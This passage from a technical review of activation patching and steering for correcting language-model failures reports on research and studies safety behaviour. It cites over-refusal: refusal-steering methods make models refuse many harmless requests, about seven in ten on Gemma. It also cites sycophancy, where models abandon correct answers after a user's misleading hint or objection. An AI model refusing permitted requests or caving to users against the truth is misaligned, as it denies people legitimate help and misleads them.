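Unconditional steering corrects many variants, but on Gemma it also makes the model refuse about seven in ten harmless neighbours. AlphaSteer on Qwen comes closest to a selective fix. The rankings differ on the much larger Llama-4-Scout, where AST preserved 94.5% of harmless neighbours and AlphaSteer only 74.8%. However, AlphaSteer corrected more of the harmful ones.

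The damage occurred even though Canesse and colleagues had tuned the methods to limit it. They chose the settings by their average success rate on four kinds of prompt, two harmful and two harmless, in a separate validation set. This average has the same weakness as fix rate minus break rate, because it treats harmful and harmless requests as equally common. Milder settings would probably be better for a chatbot whose users mostly ask harmless questions.

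### Local damage and general ability

The usual check on a model's general ability is an exam such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Canesse and colleagues ran it for every combination of method and model. Four of these show that it can't replace a test on close neighbours, nor the other way round:

| Method and model | Change in MMLU accuracy | Change in preservation of harmless neighbours |
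|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.07 points | −26.3 points |
| CAST, Gemma-3-4B | −0.52 points | −22.0 points |
| AlphaSteer, Mistral-7B | −10.29 points | −3.4 points |
| AdaSteer, Mistral-7B | −11.85 points | −3.2 points |

With CAST, Llama's exam score barely changes, but the model starts refusing about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. A likely reason is that exam questions seldom resemble harmful requests, so the condition is rarely met and the model answers most of the exam unedited. The harmless neighbours share words or structure with harmful requests and meet the condition much more often. In the last two rows, the model's behaviour on the neighbours barely changes, but it loses more than ten points on the exam. Canesse and colleagues emphasise the first pattern, but the second is just as good a reason to run both tests.

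A small change in an exam score can also hide larger changes in both directions. The change is a net figure, like Li and Li's gain of 55, so an edit that breaks 500 answers and fixes 490 others looks almost harmless. Counting the broken and fixed answers separately requires no additional runs.

The preservation score counts any response that isn't a refusal, so a muddled or false answer to a harmless question scores as well as a good one. The classifier, WildGuard, agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92.6% of 202 responses, and it misclassified refusals as compliance more often than the reverse. Actual damage may therefore be slightly worse than the scores indicate.

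The choice of neighbours matters more. When Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write the neighbours instead, the methods kept the same overall ranking, but CAST's preservation score fell from 70.8 to 60.6 on Llama and from 76.8 to 66.4 on Gemma. The loss of 26.3 points is therefore one of several possible estimates.

### Using PatchBench for fix sets

Canesse and colleagues call the four methods activation patching, but all four are steering methods, because they add learned directions to many layers and use no donor run. PatchBench can therefore be used to test fix sets, but its results don't cover them. A fix set edits far fewer places than these methods do, so it might do less damage, or it might depend on details of one prompt and fail on the harmful variants.

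The benchmark would also make it easier to find donors. The four unedited models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts, although they had answered every original request. So many failures should have a variant with different punctuation or spelling that the same model refuses. This variant could serve as the donor run, but the experimenter would have to exclude that variant from the score. A fix set would also have to beat the unedited model's correction score, since rewording alone accounts for that much.

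Neighbours can be built for other failures in the same way. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the variants to correct would reword the question or reverse the order of the numbers. The neighbours to preserve would include "Which is smaller?", for which 9.11 is the right answer, and the question about software versions. An edit that favours 9.8 regardless of the question would fail on both neighbours, even if it corrected all the variants.

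### Drift in unrelated text

Exams score each response only as right or wrong. A more sensitive test is to check whether the edit changes any text unrelated to it. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can differ even without an edit, and the test has to remove this randomness.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use the same random numbers to sample from a model before and after an edit, so that any change in the output is due to the edit. Sampling from a model is equivalent to adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. Suppose "weightlifter" has a logit of 2.0 and "player" 1.5, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 0.6. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the model writes "weightlifter". If an edit lowers the first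 logit by 0.3, the totals become 2.0 and 2.1, and the model writes "player". For a sentence that already exists, they draw random numbers that would have led the unedited model to write it, and reuse them in the edited model.

They prompted GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B with the first five words of Wikipedia sentences and compared 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens for each edit. The edits included steering towards honesty, steering along a gender direction, and weight changes by MEMIT, a successor to ROME. One weight change altered the Louvre's location to Rome, and another altered the koala's home to New Zealand. Ideally, nearly all the continuations would have stayed the same. MEMIT changed them least, but the edit distance, the amount of rewriting needed to turn one text into the other, was still 10–15% of the maximum. The steering methods changed more. Small differences accumulate because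 each changed token becomes part of the context for the next.

Edit distance also counts some harmless changes, such as replacing one sentence about an athlete with another that is just as good. But the test shows that these supposedly narrow edits changed text about unrelated subjects. In sentences about the Louvre, the subject of the edit, the edited model often changed other details along with the city, and 45.4% of the 75 sentences still placed the museum in Paris.

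A larger study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026), measures which behaviours change and by how much. It defines 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, taking the initiative and admitting uncertainty. The researchers steered three models along directions for about 50 of these and had a language model rate each response on all 67, from 1 to 4. They used about 128,000 responses per model.

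Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, which is modest, especially as it covers the full range of strengths that still produced normal text. But random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007, so the effects depend on what the direction represents, not just on disturbance. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which responses became longer and more helpful-looking or shorter and blunter, so an experimenter with little time could check for that first.

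These side effects are hard to predict from the directions themselves. The effect often depends on which of two directions is steered, and the angle between them can't show this. A wide angle between a new steering direction and one that matters for safety, such as refusal, is therefore less reassuring than developers sometimes assume. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model express uncertainty more often, while steering towards expressing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of directions with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and closeness to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the effect on refusals.

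Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that estimates how a direction changes as it passes through the later layers. It correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68–78% of cases. That is accurate enough to help decide what to test first, but the tests are still necessary. They steered at every token of the prompt and the response, so their numbers don't apply to a fix set that changes a few activations at one or two positions. Measuring the side effects of a fix set would require running the same 67 ratings with only those edits in place.

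## Why an edit can flip the answer without correcting the cause

An edit can pass every test for side effects and still leave the original fault in place. If a model fails to recall Australia's capital, patching in a donor activation that already carries "Canberra" will correct the output without repairing the recall. That may not matter to someone who only needs this one answer, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what went wrong or reuse the edit.

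### A route the model did not use

A successful denoising patch doesn't show that the model normally relies on the edited part. In the toy circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda, component C needs both A and B to be right (AND) or only one of them (OR). If all three are wrong in the failing run and right in the donor run, patching them one at a time has these effects:

| Arrangement | Denoising: single patches that restore the answer | Noising: single patches that break it |
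|---|---|---|
| AND | C | A, B or C |
| OR | A, B or C | C |

In the AND arrangement, a search for a fix set returns C without showing that A and B had both gone wrong. In a real failure, perhaps only A went wrong. Restoring A then corrects the answer while restoring B does nothing, which helps to locate the fault, although patching C also corrects the answer.

In the OR arrangement, an edit can correct the answer without repairing the faulty component. For example, A might recall the capital from memory, while B repeats a city mentioned earlier in the prompt. The failing prompt mentions no city, and A recalls the wrong one. If the donor prompt mentions Canberra, copying B's output into the failing run corrects the answer, but A still recalls the wrong city.

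Path patching can reveal more about how an activation affects the output. An ordinary patch changes the activation for every later component that reads it, whereas path patching gives the new value to one chosen component and leaves the others with the old one. Path patching can distinguish a component that affects the output through a second component from one that affects it directly while the second only strengthens or weakens its signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result for both. Path patching could also help show whether the two fixes for the decimal error act on one chain of components or on separate ones.

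### A dormant pathway

Patching along a single direction can create a route that the model doesn't normally use at all. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that computes three hidden values from a number $x$ and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

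The value $h_1$ varies with the input, but the output ignores it, so it is causally disconnected. The value $h_2$ is dormant: it is always 0, but changing it would change the output. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. If the failing run has $x = 1$ and the donor run has $x = 5$, patching gives these results:

| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
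| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ along it only because $h_1$ differs, but closing that gap moves $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2 each. Only the change in $h_2$ affects the output, and it adds 4. The patch therefore reproduces the donor's answer without changing $h_3$. Copying the donor's values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

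MLP layers have many directions where this can happen. In the smallest GPT-2, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used the sentences about John and Mary and tried to make the model give the repeated name by changing its information about which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They found one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

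| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

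When the reduction exceeds 100%, the model scores the repeated name higher on average. Removing the part of the MLP direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output eliminates most of that direction's effect, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. Later layers together read the whole residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues defined the disconnected part of that direction as whatever the name movers' queries can't read. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the layer has learned.

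They expect such directions in any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The layer receives the information passed between those components, so some disconnected direction is likely to vary with it, and some other direction can usually push the output toward the desired answer. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because every update at a token position passes through it. LOCA edits the residual stream, so its fix sets should be less prone to this problem than sets of trained MLP directions.

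### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the term "illusion". They see these directions as reflecting how a network represents information.

Their main objection is that removing the disconnected part also makes good directions look bad. In the toy network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal, but the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ has a disconnected part. Removing it leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

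That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length one, which Wu and colleagues say in a footnote makes the problem worse. In fact, rescaling restores the full effect and brings the output to 5. But the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps two fifths of its effect, more than $h_3$ does. So neither version of the test can identify the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden values makes the "illusory" direction carry the signal. In GPT-2, this rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which they consider a less natural description of the model.

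Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, because the model solves 91.6% of the task. They point out that if the right token's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would roughly halve but no answer would change. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so three such edits together could flip the answer. Both points hold for fix sets. The MLP direction would rarely be a fix set by itself, but a search that adds edits by their effect on the logit difference could well include it.

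The part of the dispute most relevant to fix sets is about training on a single case. Makelov and colleagues trained some directions in GPT-2 XL to replace one fact with another, using only one pair of facts for each direction. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction can learn to produce the donor's answer and probably wouldn't work on any other fact. In the conference version, published under the same title, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version.

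Both sides therefore have reason to distrust a direction trained on one example, and a direction meant to correct a single failure would be trained that way. They still disagree about whether we can learn anything about how the model works from a pathway that becomes active only under patching. A fix set that copies whole activations or uses a fixed list of directions leaves fewer ways for the search to create such a pathway, though it doesn't rule one out.

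### States the model never produces

More generally, an edit can put the model into a state that no input would produce, and a dormant pathway is one example of this problem. If the normal activations of two neurons all lie within distance 1 of the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both qualify. But combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and outside the normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that copying coordinates between points in a convex shape can produce a point outside it, unless the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

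They then looked for such divergence in real models. They tested three methods: adding the average difference in activations between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching along directions found by a variant of DAS. They compared the edited activations with normal ones using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of normal activations.

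This doesn't make the results of those methods wrong. If later layers ignore the unusual part of an activation, it does no harm to a claim about the output. To show when it does matter, Grant and colleagues constructed a small network with three hidden units, whose activations add up to a score. A positive score means class A. They edited two inputs from class B by adding the average difference between the classes:

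| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| class B, first input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| class B, second input, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, and the score doesn't show that they work differently. The first edited input activates unit 3, which is inactive for every normal input, while the second activates unit 1, as a normal class A input can. Checking which units become active would reveal the difference.

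An extended version of the network, which adds a number representing the context and a third class, C, shows how such a fix can fail later. The edited input is classified as A while the context number is below 0.75, but as C above that. An unedited input wouldn't switch to C at any value below 1. A test that only used context values below 0.75 would miss this failure.

These harmful cases come from networks designed to produce them. Grant and colleagues show that divergence is common in language models but don't measure how often it activates a hidden pathway in these models. The risk is still plausible for fix sets, because a donor activation that is normal by itself may be abnormal in combination with the rest of the failing run.

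#### Bringing edits back towards normal activations

One remedy is to move the edited activation to the nearest point between normal ones. In the small network, this removes the activation of unit 3, so the first edit no longer works. But it also cancels the second edit, even though that edit used a normal unit. Both edited inputs move to the midpoint between the two class A inputs, where the score is 0. So a point between normal activations may not behave like any of them.

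Grant and colleagues prefer to prevent divergence while training the direction. They collect normal activations that already have the properties the edit should produce, average them, and penalise the edited activation for its distance from that average. On synthetic data, training with this penalty instead of the usual objective reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Lower divergence was also associated with higher accuracy on new classes, explaining 73% of the variation. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small penalty to the usual objective reduced divergence without lowering accuracy.

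An edit trained with the penalty may still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also only works on edits that are trained, so it could be used in learning a mask or direction but can't improve activations simply copied from a donor run.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, checks for divergence after each patch. It fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to each component's usual activations and calculates how unusual the patched activation $a$ is:

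$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a-\mu)}$$

By default, the library flags values above 2. It labels a flagged activation "pernicious" if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs, and harmless otherwise.

Both thresholds are questionable for fix sets. For a vector of 128 numbers that follows the fitted distribution exactly, $D$ is typically about 11, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every normal activation unless the user adjusts it for the vector's size. A fix set also has a large effect by design, so any flagged edit that works well will count as pernicious. A better threshold for $D$ would come from normal activations held out when fitting the distribution. Even then, a high $D$ is only a reason to look for a hidden pathway.

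### When other components compensate

The rest of the model can also respond to an edit in a way that hides its effect. In GPT-2, disabling one of the name mover heads causes backup heads to take over part of its work. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report that McGrath's team found the backup restores about 0.7 of what the disabled component contributed, so only 0.3 of its effect remains visible. Backup heads are a real example of an OR arrangement, so noising an important head can make it look nearly irrelevant.

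A fix set can grow when other heads compensate for an edit. Suppose a failing run has a logit difference of −1.0, and one head contributes −2.0 by favouring the wrong token. Removing that head would bring the difference to +1.0 if nothing else changed. But if a backup head replaces 70% of the lost contribution, the difference only rises to −0.4 and the answer stays wrong. The experimenter then has to hold the backup head at its original value too, so the fix takes two edits instead of one.

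Backup heads can make a fix set smaller. If a head copies the wrong name, and disabling it activates a backup head that copies the right one, that single edit corrects the answer. The fix set then doesn't include the head that supplies the right name. If several heads can each do the same job, there may be a different fix set for each.

An edit to one head can have a weak effect because the information is spread across several heads, even if no other head has compensated. Wu and colleagues searched layer 8 of GPT-2 for information about name order. A direction trained on any single head's output flipped none of the answers, and one trained on the two most important heads together flipped fewer than 20%. A direction in the layer's combined attention output flipped about 48%.

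To distinguish compensation from spread-out information, one can repeat the edit while holding all later heads and MLPs at their values from the unedited failing run. If the edit's effect grows, later components were counteracting it. If the effect shrinks, part of it came through those components.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

If an edit can change the answer through a different mechanism, it may work in a place where the model doesn't store the relevant information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's probability each group of MLP layers restored. They then used ROME to change one layer's weights to make the model give a false answer, and checked whether the edit worked best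 where tracing had found the fact.

Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME averaged more than 96% of the maximum possible score at every layer tested except the last. Scores at the other layers varied so little that even a good measure of a fact's location would have had little to predict. But the high scores are also evidence that an edit doesn't have to target the place where a fact is stored, since tracing often located facts well outside the layers that ROME normally edits.

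Hase and colleagues also tried a task closer to finding a fix set. They obscured the subject with noise, as causal tracing does, and edited the weights to restore the right answer. The tracing results were somewhat related to editing success on this task, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

Makelov and colleagues suggest that ROME may succeed by creating a pathway through a layer that never stored the fact. They approximated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with changes along a single direction in the MLP's activations, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. Without its disconnected part, the approximation had almost no effect. Creating a pathway is acceptable for an editing method, whose purpose is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. Similarly, the location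 of a working fix set doesn't show where the failure began.

### Checks that separate the cases

No single control covers all these possibilities, but most of them require only a few more runs:

| Check | Procedure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| both directions | copy the same units from the failing run into the donor run | whether the right answer depended on those units |
| random sets of equal size | copy donor values at randomly chosen units | whether many other edits would have worked |
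| random values of equal size | change the chosen units by the same amount in random directions | whether disturbance is enough |
| whole activation | copy the full activation instead of one direction | a possible dormant pathway |
| disconnected part removed | patch along what remains of the direction | reliance on information that the output ignores |
| later components held fixed | keep them at their values from the failing run | compensation, or an effect that passes through them |
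| comparison with normal activations | measure divergence and look for newly active units | a state that the model doesn't normally produce |

If copying the failing values into the donor run makes its answer wrong, the right answer depended on those units in that run. If the answer stays right, the fix may have used a different route, or other units may have acted as a backup. Disrupting the suspected backups at the same time can help distinguish these explanations.

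Random sets should contain the same types of units as the fix set, from similar layers. If 100 of them all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of such sets work. That bound may be too loose after a long search. To choose eight of 1,024 heads, forward greedy search tests 8,164 candidate sets, so it could easily find one that works by accident even if only one in a thousand does. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 random sets without a success.

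The control with random values keeps the fix set's locations and replaces only the content of each edit. For a unit with value $a_i$ in the failing run and $r_i$ in the donor run, the random version is

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + \|r_i - a_i\|\, u_i$$

where $u_i$ is a random direction of length one. This is norm-matched because the change has the same length as the original edit. The experimenter should repeat it with many draws and count how often the answer flips.

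A fix that does no better than these random changes probably works by disturbing the model. Doing better than them is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random change to 4,096 numbers typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction that matters. Substituting values from a correct run on an unrelated prompt is a harder test, since those values resemble what the model normally computes. An edit that activates a dormant pathway can pass both tests, because its direction depends on the donor's information. Detecting such an edit requires copying the whole activation or removing the disconnected part, and even these tests can mislead. In Llama 3.2 3B, Wong and colleagues' single direction worked much better than the whole vector, which is also what a dormant pathway would produce. The probable reason, however, was that the whole vector carried over conflicting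 details from the donor prompt.

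## Whether a fix works on other cases

A search that tries enough edits on one wrong answer will probably find one that flips it, even if none of them has anything to do with the cause. If each edit works by luck with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ edits works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each edit independently has a 0.1% chance ($p$) of correcting a given case, a search through 2,400 edits has a 91% chance of finding at least one that works. That edit still has only a 0.1% chance of correcting the next case, so the search has overfitted to one case. To detect this, an experimenter can set aside some failures of the same kind before the search and test the chosen edit on them.

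### 2,400 tries per question

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* shows how much trying many patches can achieve. The experiments use the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. For each question, the model writes out its reasoning in the donor run and has to give only the final number in the failing run. A patch copies the residual-stream vector at one token of the reasoning to the last position of the direct-answer prompt, in the same layer. The model then continues from there.

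| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Right with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Right after a single patch, by group of layers | 20–31% | 25–34% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The researchers patched about half of Llama's 32 layers, so there are 16 × 150 = 2,400 possible patches for a piece of reasoning with 150 tokens. If these were independent, a success rate of 0.22% per patch would be enough to rescue 99.5% of the questions. At the actual success rates, about 24 independent patches would be enough. Neighbouring tokens and layers hold similar vectors, so real patches are not independent, but the 99.5% is still clearly very weak evidence about how well any particular patch works.

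The results for different kinds of output make this easier to see. These are for Llama:

| What the model wrote after the patch | Share of outputs that were right | Questions with at least one right output |
|---|---|---|
| full reasoning | 62.5% | 99.0% |
| equations only | 51.8% | 97.0% |
| abbreviated reasoning | 36.6% | 94.2% |
| a bare answer | 10.8% | 92.7% |
| mostly noise | 3.0% | 29.2% |

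Even output that was mostly noise contained a right answer for 29.2% of the questions. The scoring takes the last number in the output, so a number that is right by accident counts as correct. One listed rescue answers a question about the price of birthday candles with just "12", which is correct but is also the age of one of the children in the question.

As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each vector with a random one of the same length. The answer stayed right in 20.7% of cases. They conclude that most of the effect depends on the content of the vector, which is fair for the average patch, but the control doesn't show how many questions random vectors could correct. If the success rate were 20.7% for every question, two dozen random vectors would nearly always include one that works. The number of questions corrected would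 probably be lower than this implies, because some questions have far more successful patches than others and so count for more in the average.

The study excluded patches that had failed because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance, but a control for the 99.5% would have to count those successes. Another useful baseline would be how often at least one of 2,400 ordinary sampled answers to each question is right, which the study did not measure.

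### One location for every question

A harder test uses the same location for every question. A location is a relative position in the reasoning together with a layer, and the vector still comes from each question's own reasoning. The researchers first chose the location that rescued the most questions, then the one that rescued the most of the remaining questions, and so on.

When the model could produce a long output, the best single location in the first quarter of the reasoning rescued 71% of questions under one length limit and 80% under a higher one. No single location in the later quarters rescued more than 24%. With fewer than 25 tokens of output, the last quarter did best, but only after the search had collected at least 50 locations.

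The researchers apparently chose and scored these locations on the same questions, but this can't have inflated the figures by much. A quarter of a 150-token trace contains about 600 locations. With 1,319 questions, chance would raise the best score among them by about four points, far less than the gap between 71% and 24%.

The longer lists of locations are less impressive because a question counts as rescued if any location on the list works. A list of 50 is 50 separate edits, and anyone using it on a new question would have to know which one to pick.

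### Repairing a step or reasoning aloud

Patching at the early location works on many questions, but it may just start the model explaining its reasoning rather than supply a missing piece of the solution. The vector comes from a run in which the model had just begun such an explanation. After the patch, the model can still read the question, so it may continue explaining and solve the problem in writing, as it does 84.6% of the time when someone asks for the steps.

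Several results fit this explanation. The best early location gets close to that 84.6%, but only if the model has room to write. Vectors from the first quarter of the reasoning produce full reasoning in 21.9% of patches, compared with 9.8% for the last quarter. When the model gives only an answer after a patch, it is right 10.8% of the time, hardly more often than without a patch.

The patch can work even when the donor run gets the answer wrong. In one question, a 300-gram bag of chips holds five servings, and the person can still eat 0.8 of a serving. The donor run multiplied 0.8 by the weight of the whole bag and answered 240 grams. When the researchers copied the vector at the word "each" from this run, the patch led to a second attempt at the problem rather than correcting the faulty multiplication. In that attempt, the model divided the bag's weight by five first and got the correct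 answer of 48 grams.

The researchers may still be right that single vectors hold information about the solution. Late vectors sometimes lead to a right answer within 25 tokens, which is hard to explain as the model reasoning aloud. A decisive control for early vectors would be to patch in a vector from the same location in the reasoning about a *different* question. If that works about as well, the patch switches the model into another way of answering, and an instruction to show the steps would achieve the same without any edit.

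### Eight heads that undo a bad hint

Some edits carry over to new failures of the same kind. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt contains a cue towards a wrong option. It uses four types of cue: a user's guess ("I think the answer is B"), a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example that shows the same question with the wrong label.

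Gupta and colleagues ran each question with the cue, which gave the failing run, and without it, which gave the donor run. In the failing run, they replaced the outputs of attention heads in a band of middle layers with those from the donor run, one head at a time and only at the last prompt token, and ranked the heads by how many wrong answers each corrected. They then replaced the outputs of the top eight or sixteen heads together and counted how many of about 150 other failures per model this corrected.

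| Model | Eight heads | Sixteen heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads corrected 2–5% on average and never more than 8%. In Llama, a fifth of the test failures had also been used to choose the heads. Even if the edit corrected all of these, it must have corrected 90% of the rest, so the overlap has little effect on the result. In a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, seven heads corrected 89% of the failures used to choose them and 80% of new ones. A drop of this size is consistent with mild overfitting.

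In a more demanding test, Gupta and colleagues chose eight heads using three types of cue and tested them on the fourth. Editing these heads corrected 81–98% of the failures in Llama, depending on the type left out, and 60–75% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of heads corrected 1–6% on average. The fix therefore doesn't depend on the wording of one type of cue.

The eight heads found in Meta's own chat model also work on related models, though less well. When the researchers trained the base version of Llama on 200 general examples of an assistant answering questions, it began to follow cues in chat format. The same eight heads corrected 54–73% of these new failures.

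The results are much weaker when models answer open questions in their own words instead of choosing from multiple options. On open questions, the heads corrected 15.6% of Gemma-2-2B's failures, while random sets of the same number of heads corrected up to 7.1%. In Llama, the heads corrected 4 of 56 failures, one more than the best random set.

### What the eight heads preserve

Cued prompts that the model had already answered correctly would show whether the edit leaves right answers alone, but Gupta and colleagues don't give a figure for these with the eight-head edit. Prompts without a cue can't show this, because the donor run and the edited run are identical, so the edit does nothing.

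In a related failure, the model answers correctly but gives in when the user objects. Overwriting a few attention heads chosen in advance corrected 75% of these cases in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama. Where the model had kept its answer without the edit, it still did so with the edit in 99–100% of cases.

The edit brings back the answer the model would have given without the cue, so it should also undo a good correction when the user's hint is right and the model would otherwise be wrong. The recovery figures don't show this problem because the test includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. The researchers tested for it with a different edit, which cuts every layer's attention to the cue to a tenth of its strength. In Gemma-2-2B, that edit removed 75% of the extra wrong answers caused by a misleading hint and 76% of the extra right answers caused by a helpful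 one.

The donor run also limits the practical use of the eight heads. Knowing where the cue takes effect helps with other questions, since the locations stay the same, but the values for each question come from a new run without the cue. Anyone who can produce that run already has the model's uncued answer and doesn't need the edit. When the donor run gives no clear right answer, editing the same locations may achieve nothing, as with Sandoval's edit on 10.9 and 10.11.

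### Steering a search that has gone wrong

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tried to find an edit that improves reasoning in general. They trained a small model (3 million parameters) from scratch on a puzzle that gives it six numbers and a target to reach by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The model writes down every step and can mark a line of attempts as abandoned and go back. After training, it solved 71% of puzzles.

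The small model made a thorough search possible. A program could check after each step whether the target could still be reached. Linear classifiers trained on the activations predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94 near the end of the reasoning. This means that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time.

Steering along the classifiers' directions didn't help. The researchers chose the settings on one set of puzzles and tested them on 256 others. Steering all 22 attention heads corrected 3 wrong answers and made 7 right answers wrong. Directions calculated from the difference between average activations corrected 5 answers and made 4 wrong in their best setting. Directions trained to make the right answer more likely corrected 5 and made 3 wrong.

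These counts are too small to show that steering does harm, since ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 3 to 7 about a third of the time. But the counts do rule out a large benefit, because about 74 of the 256 answers were presumably wrong without steering, and steering corrected 3 to 5 of them. The edits were strong enough to change how long the model's reasoning was and how often it backtracked. Steering at more positions mostly increased the number of correct answers that became wrong.

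More specifically, the trained directions may have failed because training didn't match the test. During training, the model's own written steps stayed fixed, and the direction had to raise the probability of a right expression at the end. In the test, the model wrote new steps from the point of the edit, and a direction that helps it write down the right expression at the end doesn't necessarily help it find that expression.

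### Why one failure is easier to fix than the other

When a misleading cue causes the failure, the model can already answer the question. The cue is a few words in the prompt that act through a small number of heads at the point where the model chooses its answer. Restoring those heads lets the model give the answer it has already worked out.

In the arithmetic puzzle, the model may have no right answer yet. It needs the next useful step, which depends on the numbers, and a fixed direction can't supply that because it stays the same for every puzzle. At most, it can change a general tendency, such as how readily the model gives up on a line of attempts. A signal that the search is going badly may be accurate without indicating what to do instead.

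Fixed directions can work well when only a tendency has to change. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the base Llama's average activation at layer 12 from that of a version trained as an assistant. When they added the difference to the base model, it chose the cued wrong option on 87% of 120 items that they hadn't used to calculate the difference, though 45 of these shared a question with an item they had used. A random direction left the rate at 18%. This edit causes a failure instead of correcting one, but it shows that a single fixed vector can transfer a habit across many questions. The early reasoning vectors on GSM8K may transfer a similar habit.

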